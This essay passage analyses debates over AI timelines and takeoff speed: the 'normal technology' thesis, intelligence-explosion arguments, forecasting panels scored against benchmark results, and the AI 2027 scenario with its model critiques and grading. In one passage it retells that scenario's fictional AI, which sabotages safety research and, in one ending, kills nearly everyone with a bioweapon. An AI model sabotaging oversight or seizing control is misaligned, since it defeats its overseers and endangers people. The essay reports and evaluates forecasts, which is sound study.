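Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the bottlenecks will last for decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy but took a long time to do it. They separate the invention of a method from its application in products, and both of these from its adoption. They then divide adoption in two, because people learning to use a tool is a different process from organisations rebuilding their work around it. Narayanan illustrated the stages at a World Bank conference with examples from software:

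| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
| Products | An AI code editor | Turning an impressive model into a reliable tool |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to learn new habits |
| Adaptation | Software made to suit each user | Changes to organisations, rules and laws |

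Faster progress at one stage doesn't remove the limits at the next. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although better systems exist and the drawbacks of the old ones are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast. In fields such as law, both sides may use the extra productivity against each other.

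Narayanan and Kapoor defended their essay in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). Some readers had warmed to their view because they found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this reasoning was mistaken, since they expected AI's effects to be slow even if it kept improving rapidly. They predicted that the world in 2027 would look much like 2025, but declined to describe 2035 or 2045, saying that too much depended on human choices.

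Narayanan and Kapoor cite usage figures as evidence that AI is spreading slowly. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but that included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

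The last figure supports their case less than it seems to, because they also report that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. One change to the product removed much of a real delay. Other delays, such as those from medical regulation or liability, won't disappear so easily.

Narayanan and Kapoor used to attribute the common feeling that AI was spreading at unprecedented speed to a cognitive bias. They now think the feeling has a real cause in how AI is released. People used to meet a new technology gradually, as prices fell, but AI companies release each new ability to everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. They think this has made AI spread only slightly faster.

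The essay was still shaping the debate in 2026. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) treated whether AI is normal as the fundamental question. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from the same year, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it is irrelevant to whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

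A better criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is that it is hard to test. They describe its core, that AI affects society only when people deploy it, as almost a tautology. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can accept that and add that deployment will be quick. The disagreement is therefore about how long the delays will last when AI can help remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI can't overcome limits outside itself by improving its own design. They also wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. Little more than a year later, the head of Anthropic proposed legal limits to prevent it.

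### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse made the opposing case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published a month before the Princeton essay. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months, and could bring a century of progress within a few years. They add that medicine could greatly extend healthy life, and that ordinary people could live as billionaires do now.

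MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about how little time people would have for decisions that are hard to reverse. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the bombing of Hiroshima. At ten times the speed, it would have been about eight months. They expect many such "grand challenges" close together, including new weapons, small groups using AI to seize power, and questions about the rights of digital minds. They don't think people could leave all of these to a well-behaved superintelligence, because some would arrive before it did.

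Slow adoption is a weaker objection to forecasts of new weapons or faster AI research than to forecasts of economic growth. Millions of businesses have to change how they work before AI can raise output across the economy, but a single government can build a new weapon. An AI company can also use its own system for research as soon as it works, without waiting for doctors or air traffic controllers to adopt it. The fact that 1% of ChatGPT users chose reasoning models is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI could speed up AI research.

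The objection is stronger for the later steps. A thousand AI chemists can propose new battery materials in an afternoon, but someone has to make the batteries and charge and discharge them for months to see how they age. Better theory and simulation might replace many of those experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that a century of progress in physical technology could fit into a decade depends on this, or on a great deal of automated laboratory work.

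### Short timelines with different takeoffs

Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors forecast made timelines the centre of attention, thinks the argument has since moved to how quickly the world would change after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) observed in February that even many people who don't worry much about AI now expect AGI within ten years. One said it had arrived two months earlier. She suspects they are calm because they expect a very long delay between AGI and any transformation of the physical world.

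To compare the views, Cotra asks readers to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years' worth of progress, at the average pace of the last twenty years, those fields would make in each calendar year.

People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first improve its own software for some months, while physical technology hardly changed. The resulting superintelligence would then take months or even days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. In a slow takeoff, self-improvement also requires robots and factories to make more chips, so it would build up over several years, and physical technology would already be speeding up before AI could do all of the science. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think AI scientists might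 make research modestly faster or merely keep it from slowing down.

Two people who agree on the exact date of AGI will still want very different policies if one expects a six-month lead in AI to become a lead of centuries in weapons and the other expects it to remain about six months. Cotra adds that people with the shortest timelines often have a milder kind of AGI in mind. If one person uses "AGI" to mean a very good office assistant and another uses it to mean a system that can do everything a person can, they may seem to disagree about takeoff when they are only measuring it from different starting points.

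Her question is better than asking when "superintelligence" will arrive, because physical technology produces things that people can measure. But it shares a problem with Kurzweil's twenty thousand years of progress, since nobody can say how many years a new kind of spacecraft is worth. It would work better to track single measures, such as the cost of storing a unit of energy in a battery. If that cost used to halve at a regular interval, researchers can check whether the interval shrinks as AI takes over the research.

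### What flat statistics rule out

Yudkowsky expects no speed-up before a sudden takeoff, and Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption takes decades. Both sides therefore expected ordinary growth in 2026, so it doesn't favour either view.

Flat growth can still be evidence against a gradual takeoff. A reader might start out thinking that a sudden takeoff by 2031, a gradual takeoff by 2031 and normal technology are equally likely. The reader might also think that growth of 3% in 2026 had a 95% chance under the sudden takeoff and normal technology views, but only a 40% chance under the gradual view, since a gradual takeoff should be showing by now. After seeing growth of 3%, the reader should put the gradual takeoff at 17% and each of the others at 41%. The sudden takeoff has become more likely, but only because the gradual one has become less likely. Believers in a sudden takeoff can't claim the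 flat figures as a success, and they still need other evidence that a sudden change is coming.

Davidson did count the statistics as evidence, writing in 2021 that the absence of warning signs was a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come within about twenty years. His reasoning holds if automation continues at a steady pace. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 10% of tasks in a single year would raise output by 23%, so growth of 3% shows that automation isn't happening that fast now. But it doesn't show how fast automation would go after the kind of sudden improvement in AI that people who expect a fast takeoff predict.

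Some observations could distinguish between the views before growth figures can. If physical technology speeds up noticeably while people still do much of the science, that would favour Cotra's slow takeoff over both alternatives. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. If AI consistently did outperform them, that would undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that human abilities are close to the limit at such tasks, but not their argument about slow adoption.

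The best evidence for or against a sudden takeoff would come from inside AI companies. If AI did nearly all of a company's research for a year and its algorithms improved no faster than before, the case for a sudden takeoff would be much weaker. If the algorithms improved many times faster on the same chips, the dispute would then be about how long factories, laboratories and governments could hold back the effects. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

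## Expert and superforecaster panels scored against AI progress

Growth statistics can't yet settle the argument, but panels of forecasters have made narrower predictions about AI, and enough of these had come due by late 2026 to be scored. Most of their predictions about AI capabilities underestimated progress, in one case by decades. These misses are the main evidence that experts have been overcautious. Predictions about jobs and economic output were much more accurate.

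### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how people make predictions and how to improve them. Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, it held a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests). They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another.

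The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI's performance on demanding tests, and on all four AI did better than either group expected:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
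| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the chance of all four occurring would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. The experts still did better, giving the right outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did in every case.

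Across all 38 questions in the tournament, though, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a great deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

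### The current panel

In June 2025 the institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Its 339 experts come from universities, AI companies and policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

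*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares an expert panel's forecasts with events up to October 2026. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The median member of the public expected 50%. AI had scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, passing the experts' figure for 2030 about four years early. Benjamin Todd, a panelist who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, had expected only 32% by the end of 2026.

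The panel did no better on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in late 2025 expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. The benchmark's organisers keep changing the problems, which may explain the difference.

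A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 added two to that total, a smaller gain than the jump from one to five. The five-year forecast was still badly wrong.

A third measure is AI's time horizon, which the research group METR estimates as the length of software task, in a human expert's working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Todd writes, slightly inaccurately, that most people expected a horizon of three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, and that AI got there in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts as 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May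 METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was above the public's forecast but just short of the other two. However, the best result had been 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so most of the rise that the experts expected by December had happened before the survey closed.

Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

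One of the underestimates on Todd's list is doubtful. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But the institute had told panelists that the share in late 2024 was 2%, a number from an early version of an economics paper. A later version put it between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% is comparable with that midpoint, the share grew by about 40%, while the panel had expected it to double. In that case, the panelists overestimated the growth and underestimated the level because their starting figure was too low.

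Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts came closer, and that only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, though slightly. The 2022 results fit this ranking, but the ranking may already be out of date. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected a slightly longer time horizon at the end of the year than experts did. They also expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon in 2028, while experts expected it in 2030.

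### Mathematics and the year 2054

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 as the most important open questions in mathematics, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one.

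In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, though formal validation could take several years. On 6 October OpenAI announced solutions to a large batch of other open problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects what mathematicians wrote that week. One of them, Tim Santens, had thought that a result in the batch, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". The Riemann hypothesis itself, also a Millennium problem, was solved in November with the help of AI. That month Anthropic released a proof for another problem. Herbst's *167 Years, Then a Week* (2026) explains that computer scientists had treated this problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the most famous question in their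 field.

The researchers could give a median of 2054 and still see some chance of an earlier date. If they thought the chance was the same every year, a 50% chance by 2054 implies about 2.3% a year, or 4% by September 2026. The median could also be 2054 without any respondent naming that year. Adamczewski (2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*) explains that in earlier rounds of the survey, each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves, and both steps involved judgment. Other choices might have moved the date by some years, but they seem unlikely to have brought it near 2026.

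LEAP's experts came closer in 2025, when the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of them put it above 81% and another quarter below 30%. Their condition was easier to meet, though, because it also counted AI that "substantially" assisted people in solving a problem. A 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, leaves this out when it reports the result, which makes the experts seem bolder than they were. A constant chance of about 6% a year would give 60% by 2040.

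Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Five years earlier, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy had argued more simply that computers should overtake people at proving theorems by 2030, since they had overtaken them at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician's account of AI in mathematics, says that listeners took this for a joke because it had only two data points, but that it now looks conservative. An extrapolation from two points deserves little credit for being right, but this one did better than the careful surveys, which reflects badly on them.

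In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that around 2006 even very sceptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He complains that people now respond to each such event by naming a new one that would impress them. Unlike the people he criticises, the panels wrote their forecasts down, so others can check them against what happened.

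### Forecasts that were right or too high

Some forecasters have done well on AI abilities. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked readers to predict the year's results, and 421 people replied. Epoch AI analysed their answers together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
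|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, almost exactly right about FrontierMath and RE-Bench, and too cautious about the others. The SWE-bench Verified overestimate is a little larger than it seems, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the score to 71.7% before the survey ended. Forecasters who knew that score would have been predicting a further gain of 16 points, but the actual gain was 9.

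These forecasters were far from typical. Most had come through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Despite these views, their errors were fairly small and tended towards caution. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did.

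The forecasters overestimated how worried the public would become. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now. Todd agreed and counts this as a success, rightly, because some prominent people had been warning of mass unemployment. But like the flat growth figures, the lack of a large effect isn't evidence for slow diffusion over a late, sudden takeoff.

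### Why the panels ran slow

The tournament's participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology can't explain their underestimates of AI progress. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the price was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000. Critics have suggested that AI surveys attract researchers who are unusually hopeful about their field. If so, a representative sample might have underestimated progress by even more.

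Todd blames two mistakes for his own slow forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier pace, so he often forecast something in between. Suppose an ability used to double every year and now doubles every six months. After two years it will be 16 times as great if the new pace holds and 4 times as great if the old one returns. A forecast that assumes a nine-month doubling time gives about 6 times, well under half the true figure if the new pace holds. Compromise was reasonable at first, since bursts of progress often fade, but it became harder to defend with each further year at the faster pace.

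His other mistake was to think in percentage points. When AI improves steadily on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects the same percentage-point gain each time is predicting linear growth when the growth is exponential.

The odds of solving a problem can keep doubling even when doubling the score would take it above 100%. On FrontierMath, o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% in December 2024, about four doublings of the odds. The score reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, after roughly one more doubling. Reaching 75% would take only about two more. Even at one doubling a year, the score would get there around the end of 2027, whereas LEAP's median expert, answering partway through 2025, forecast 75% by 2030.

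Experts seem to keep expecting progress to slow. In spring 2026 they expected the time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by December, slightly more than doubling in about eight months. They expected it to reach eight hours, which requires about the same proportional increase again, in 2030. As a group, they therefore expected the second increase to take at least four times as long as the first. These forecasts are medians from separate questions, so it is possible that no single expert held both views.

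The superforecasters' training may have made their 2022 forecasts of AI progress worse. Most dramatic events that people ask forecasters about don't happen, which is one reason the institute's no-change rule did so well. Good forecasters therefore learn to start from how often similar events have happened and adjust cautiously. Since no AI had won an Olympiad gold medal, a forecaster using this method would have started from zero and raised the estimate only cautiously.

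Epoch AI found two further reasons in the comments that the AI Digest's respondents left about Cybench. Some had judged the test to be difficult without checking how fast scores were rising. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of attracting scrutiny.

### From short-range errors to 2050

In June 2026 the institute published the panel's forecasts of when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the people. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

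Those dates are conditional on the milestone arriving before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20%, the experts' answers imply a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their even-odds date is closer to 2057. Panelists had to predict when more than half of LEAP's members would agree that AGI exists, and people may be slow to agree. Forecasts of other people's judgments are also easy to misread. After readers objected in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its own account of a similar question about which of three scenarios panelists would choose in 2030, according to a comment on its launch post.

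The panel's error on a single benchmark, FrontierMath, is equally consistent with two different corrections to its AGI forecast. The panel expected a wait of about five years that took roughly one, so its forecast was about four years too late. If all its forecasts are four years too late, its date for AGI should move from 2050 to 2046. If all its waits are five times too long, AGI should arrive around 2031.

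The proportional correction assumes that the panel misjudged the speed of AI progress in general but was roughly right about how much progress AGI needs. The similar misses in coding, mathematics and revenue make the first assumption more plausible. The second is harder to judge from tests such as FrontierMath, which consist of well-defined problems with answers a computer can check, unlike most professional work. Ege Erdil, one of the Epoch researchers who studied explosive growth, has argued that AGI is decades away, though he doesn't expect slow progress on benchmarks. He thinks benchmarks reveal less about real work than other people believe. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models are becoming more impressive at the pace predicted by people with short timelines, but more useful at the pace predicted by people with long timelines. The revenue figures suggest that usefulness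 is catching up.

AI's progress in mathematics weakens this defence. Todd used a version of it when he doubted that success on problems with known answers would lead quickly to new discoveries, and he was wrong. Mathematics may be a favourable case for AI, because proofs can be checked, unlike most management decisions. The definition also requires success in every occupation, so the date depends on the one that is hardest for AI.

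Two attempts to link short-range accuracy with long-range views found no clear relationship. In the 2022 tournament, participants who had been more accurate on the resolved questions did not hold consistently different views of the risks by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 did very slightly better than those who expected them by then, but the difference could easily be chance. Nobody can yet improve the 2050 figure, therefore, by relying only on the panelists who got the benchmarks right. The long-range forecasts could still be biased, since a whole panel can lean the same way.

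The wording of a question can matter more than any of these corrections. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is made of tasks, so the two dates should be close, yet they are 69 years apart. A year earlier, the answers to the same two questions were 2060 and 2164. Dates that change this much with phrasing, and by 13 or 48 years between surveys, are weak evidence that AGI is far off. They are also too unstable for anyone to get a reliable earlier date by subtracting some number of years.

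The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that an AI system outranks superforecasters even on questions from prediction markets, which often call for judgment about one-off events. This result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. But asking an AI would not help either, because its record, like the panel's, comes entirely from questions that have already resolved.

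The panels have scarcely examined whether AI will speed up its own development, which could make any extrapolation from past progress too slow. METR (2025) worked with the institute on a pilot survey about this, with only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. Views on the larger panel have changed slowly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, its experts raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 is the technology of a millennium. Superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

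## The AI 2027 scenario and its grading

Unlike the forecasting panels' work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) centres on AI that speeds up its own development. It is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and runs from mid-2025 to 2030, with numbers beside the text so that readers could check the forecast as time passed. Before publishing it, Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 readers.

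### The story as a forecast

| When | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents can run errands on a computer but are unreliable |
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast |
| Mid-2026 | China's government consolidates the country's AI projects |
| End of 2026 | The speed-up reaches 1.9 times |
| Early 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's best model |
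| March 2027 | OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder" |
| Mid-2027 | Research runs at ten times the human pace |
| End of 2027 | Superintelligence |

In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that to reach the superhuman coder milestone, an AI must be as valuable to a company as thirty copies of each of its engineers, all working thirty times as fast. The Automated Coder in the group's later forecasts only has to match the engineers the company already employs.

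Lifland estimated the time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence by judging how long human researchers would need for each stage and dividing by the speed-up from AI. In his example, three years of human work at five times the pace takes about seven months. He calls his estimates of the human time rough, and the result depends on them as much as on the speed-up. If that stage required nine years of human work instead of three, it would take almost two years. In the calculation, OpenBrain gets no additional chips during the takeoff.

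Late in the story, OpenBrain's staff see signs that their AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it safe. An employee resigns and leaks the evidence, and a committee from the company and the government votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and in 2030 AIs that control a robot economy kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and makes its AI safe, though it isn't sure that it has succeeded. Lifland says the authors tried to write an ending with more time to spare, but couldn't find one whose international politics seemed realistic.

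AI 2027 also doesn't simply choose the most likely event for each month. A scenario built that way would never include an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month, even though the chance of it happening at least once over two years is about 52%.

The authors waited until November 2025, more than seven months after publication, to add a note to the scenario's website saying that 2027 was their most likely year, not their median. A title containing a single year was bound to obscure the distinction. Lifland accepts that the title helped draw more attention to the date than the authors had expected.

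### Extrapolating time horizons

The scenario's date came before the model that supports it. When the group began writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. He thought AI was very good at most things apart from long tasks, and that a few more tenfold increases in training on such tasks might be enough. METR later published its time-horizon measurements, and Lifland used them in a timelines model that mostly explained what the group already believed. Mistakes in that model therefore don't refute the date, but the model gives the date less independent support than its graphs suggested.

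A forecast from time horizons needs a path for the horizon and a threshold at which AI counts as a superhuman coder. When the group published, AI could complete tasks that take people about 15 minutes with 80% success. The model's central estimate was that this horizon would next double in 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% weight to every later doubling taking equally long, 45% to each taking 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to progress slowing down. Before allowing for any help that AI gives to research, the first two patterns work out as follows, counting 2,000 hours as a year of work:

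| 80% time horizon | Doublings needed | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5 | 23 months | 18 months |
| About six weeks of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years of work | About 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

Lifland set the threshold for a superhuman coder at tasks that take a person ten years, while another forecaster on the project set it at about six weeks. That difference shifts the forecast by more than two years if each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete takes the same time, but by about eight months if each doubling is faster than the last. Whether doublings speed up therefore matters more than the threshold.

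The model ties each doubling to growth in effective compute, and the months in the table are based on steady growth. Lifland expects that within a few years companies will no longer be able to add chips and researchers at the present rate. If AI hasn't automated much research by then, each doubling will take longer.

His main argument that each doubling will take less time than the last is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a horizon that doubles at regular intervals never reaches. He also thinks long tasks have more in common with one another than short tasks do. An AI must learn many separate things to get from one-minute to five-minute tasks, but it mostly needs to plan and correct its mistakes a little better to get from 100-year to 500-year tasks.

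These are good reasons to expect the curve to bend eventually, but they don't show when. AI's horizon could keep doubling at regular intervals until it is many years long, and only then would AI surpass people by a growing margin. The size of the effect was also a guess. Lifland recalls that he made each doubling 10% shorter than the last in the original model because that seemed "roughly reasonable". If each were only 5% shorter, reaching a ten-year horizon would take 51 months instead of 37.

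### What titotal found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. One complaint was that if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the starting point has no effect on when the horizon becomes infinite. The 45 months in the table is the first doubling time, 4.5 months, divided by 10%, so it would be the same if today's horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes.

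In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues answer that anyone who assumes a much shorter horizon today should also assume that it is doubling more slowly, which moves the whole curve later. This is consistent with their theory, in which doublings get easier as the horizon gets longer. But the date when the horizon becomes infinite still depends on a noisy estimate of the current doubling time and a guess about how quickly that time shrinks.

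Titotal also drew two curves that fit METR's past results about equally well. One becomes infinite by 2030, when the other has reached only a few months. The group agreed that the data allow many curves and said it relied more on its conceptual arguments. That describes the model fairly, but it means METR's data support a date in 2027 much less than a reader of the graphs would suppose.

The most damaging discovery was a bug in how the model calculated AI's effect on the speed of research. The model assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once it was a superhuman coder. Halfway between those points, the code used a speed-up of 3.06, the square root of 1.1 × 8.5. Lifland had meant to average only the gains above 1 (0.1 and 7.5) in the same way and then add the 1 back, which gives 1.87. When the faulty version was run backwards in time, it showed AI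 slowing research in earlier years.

Fixing the bug delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. Together with other corrections, including some from a second critic, Peter Johnson, the fix moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500.

The group calls errors like these normal in a young field, but correcting them nearly doubled the model's predicted wait, from 28 months to 55. Lifland's own judgment did better than his model. He had set his personal median at 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found.

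Lifland has since described another error. The model assumed that algorithms improve twice as fast when researchers work twice as fast, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The group's replacement model accounts for this, as Davidson's did.

Titotal also objected to a widely shared graph that showed a steep curve passing through the time horizons of past AI models and continuing into 2027. The authors had drawn the curve as a simplified illustration rather than generating it with the timelines model. Kokotajlo and Alexander had then cited new results near the curve as evidence for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to tell. Well after the critique, the group also found a coding error in the curve. Each doubling of the horizon should have been 15% faster than the last, but the code applied the 15% speedup to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm,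 which made the curve too high in 2025.

The group apologised but pointed out that a curve from the real model would have been lower in 2025, so the new results would have supported the forecast more strongly. That is true, though it was luck. Time horizons grew in 2025 at 104% of the pace predicted by a central path from the model, and at 66% of the pace predicted by the published curve.

Titotal and Lifland also disagree more broadly about how such a model should be used. Titotal thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on one with so little evidence behind it. Lifland replies that someone deciding whether to start law school has to guess when AGI will arrive, because ignoring the question amounts to assuming that it is far away. Lifland is right that it is better to state the guess than to leave it implicit, but Titotal was also right that the code, graphs and appendices made this guess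 look firmer than it was. The group has since added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

### Two gradings

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. For each numerical prediction, the group estimated how fast events had moved relative to the scenario. It averaged the results within categories such as revenue and computing power, then averaged the categories, so that the seven predictions about computing power wouldn't dominate. By this measure, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%.

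| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's head start on its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The benchmark miss was larger than it looks because the best score was already 72% when AI 2027 appeared. The score then rose by 2.5 points, while AI 2027 had predicted a rise of 13. OpenAI's valuation also grew much more slowly than predicted, taking about six months to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion instead of about two months.

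The group judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. As predicted, agents that could book a trip or order a meal appeared in 2025 but struggled to find users, while programming agents became valuable. Some of the other correct predictions were easy to make. For example, the scenario describes a company document setting out rules for its AI, but the group acknowledges that such documents existed before it published.

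In the scenario, the takeoff lasts throughout 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from about the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The group adjusted this range to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because it expected the supply of chips and researchers to grow more slowly in future. The method assumes that a takeoff would lag behind the scenario by the same proportion as revenues and test scores did, which nobody has been able to check.

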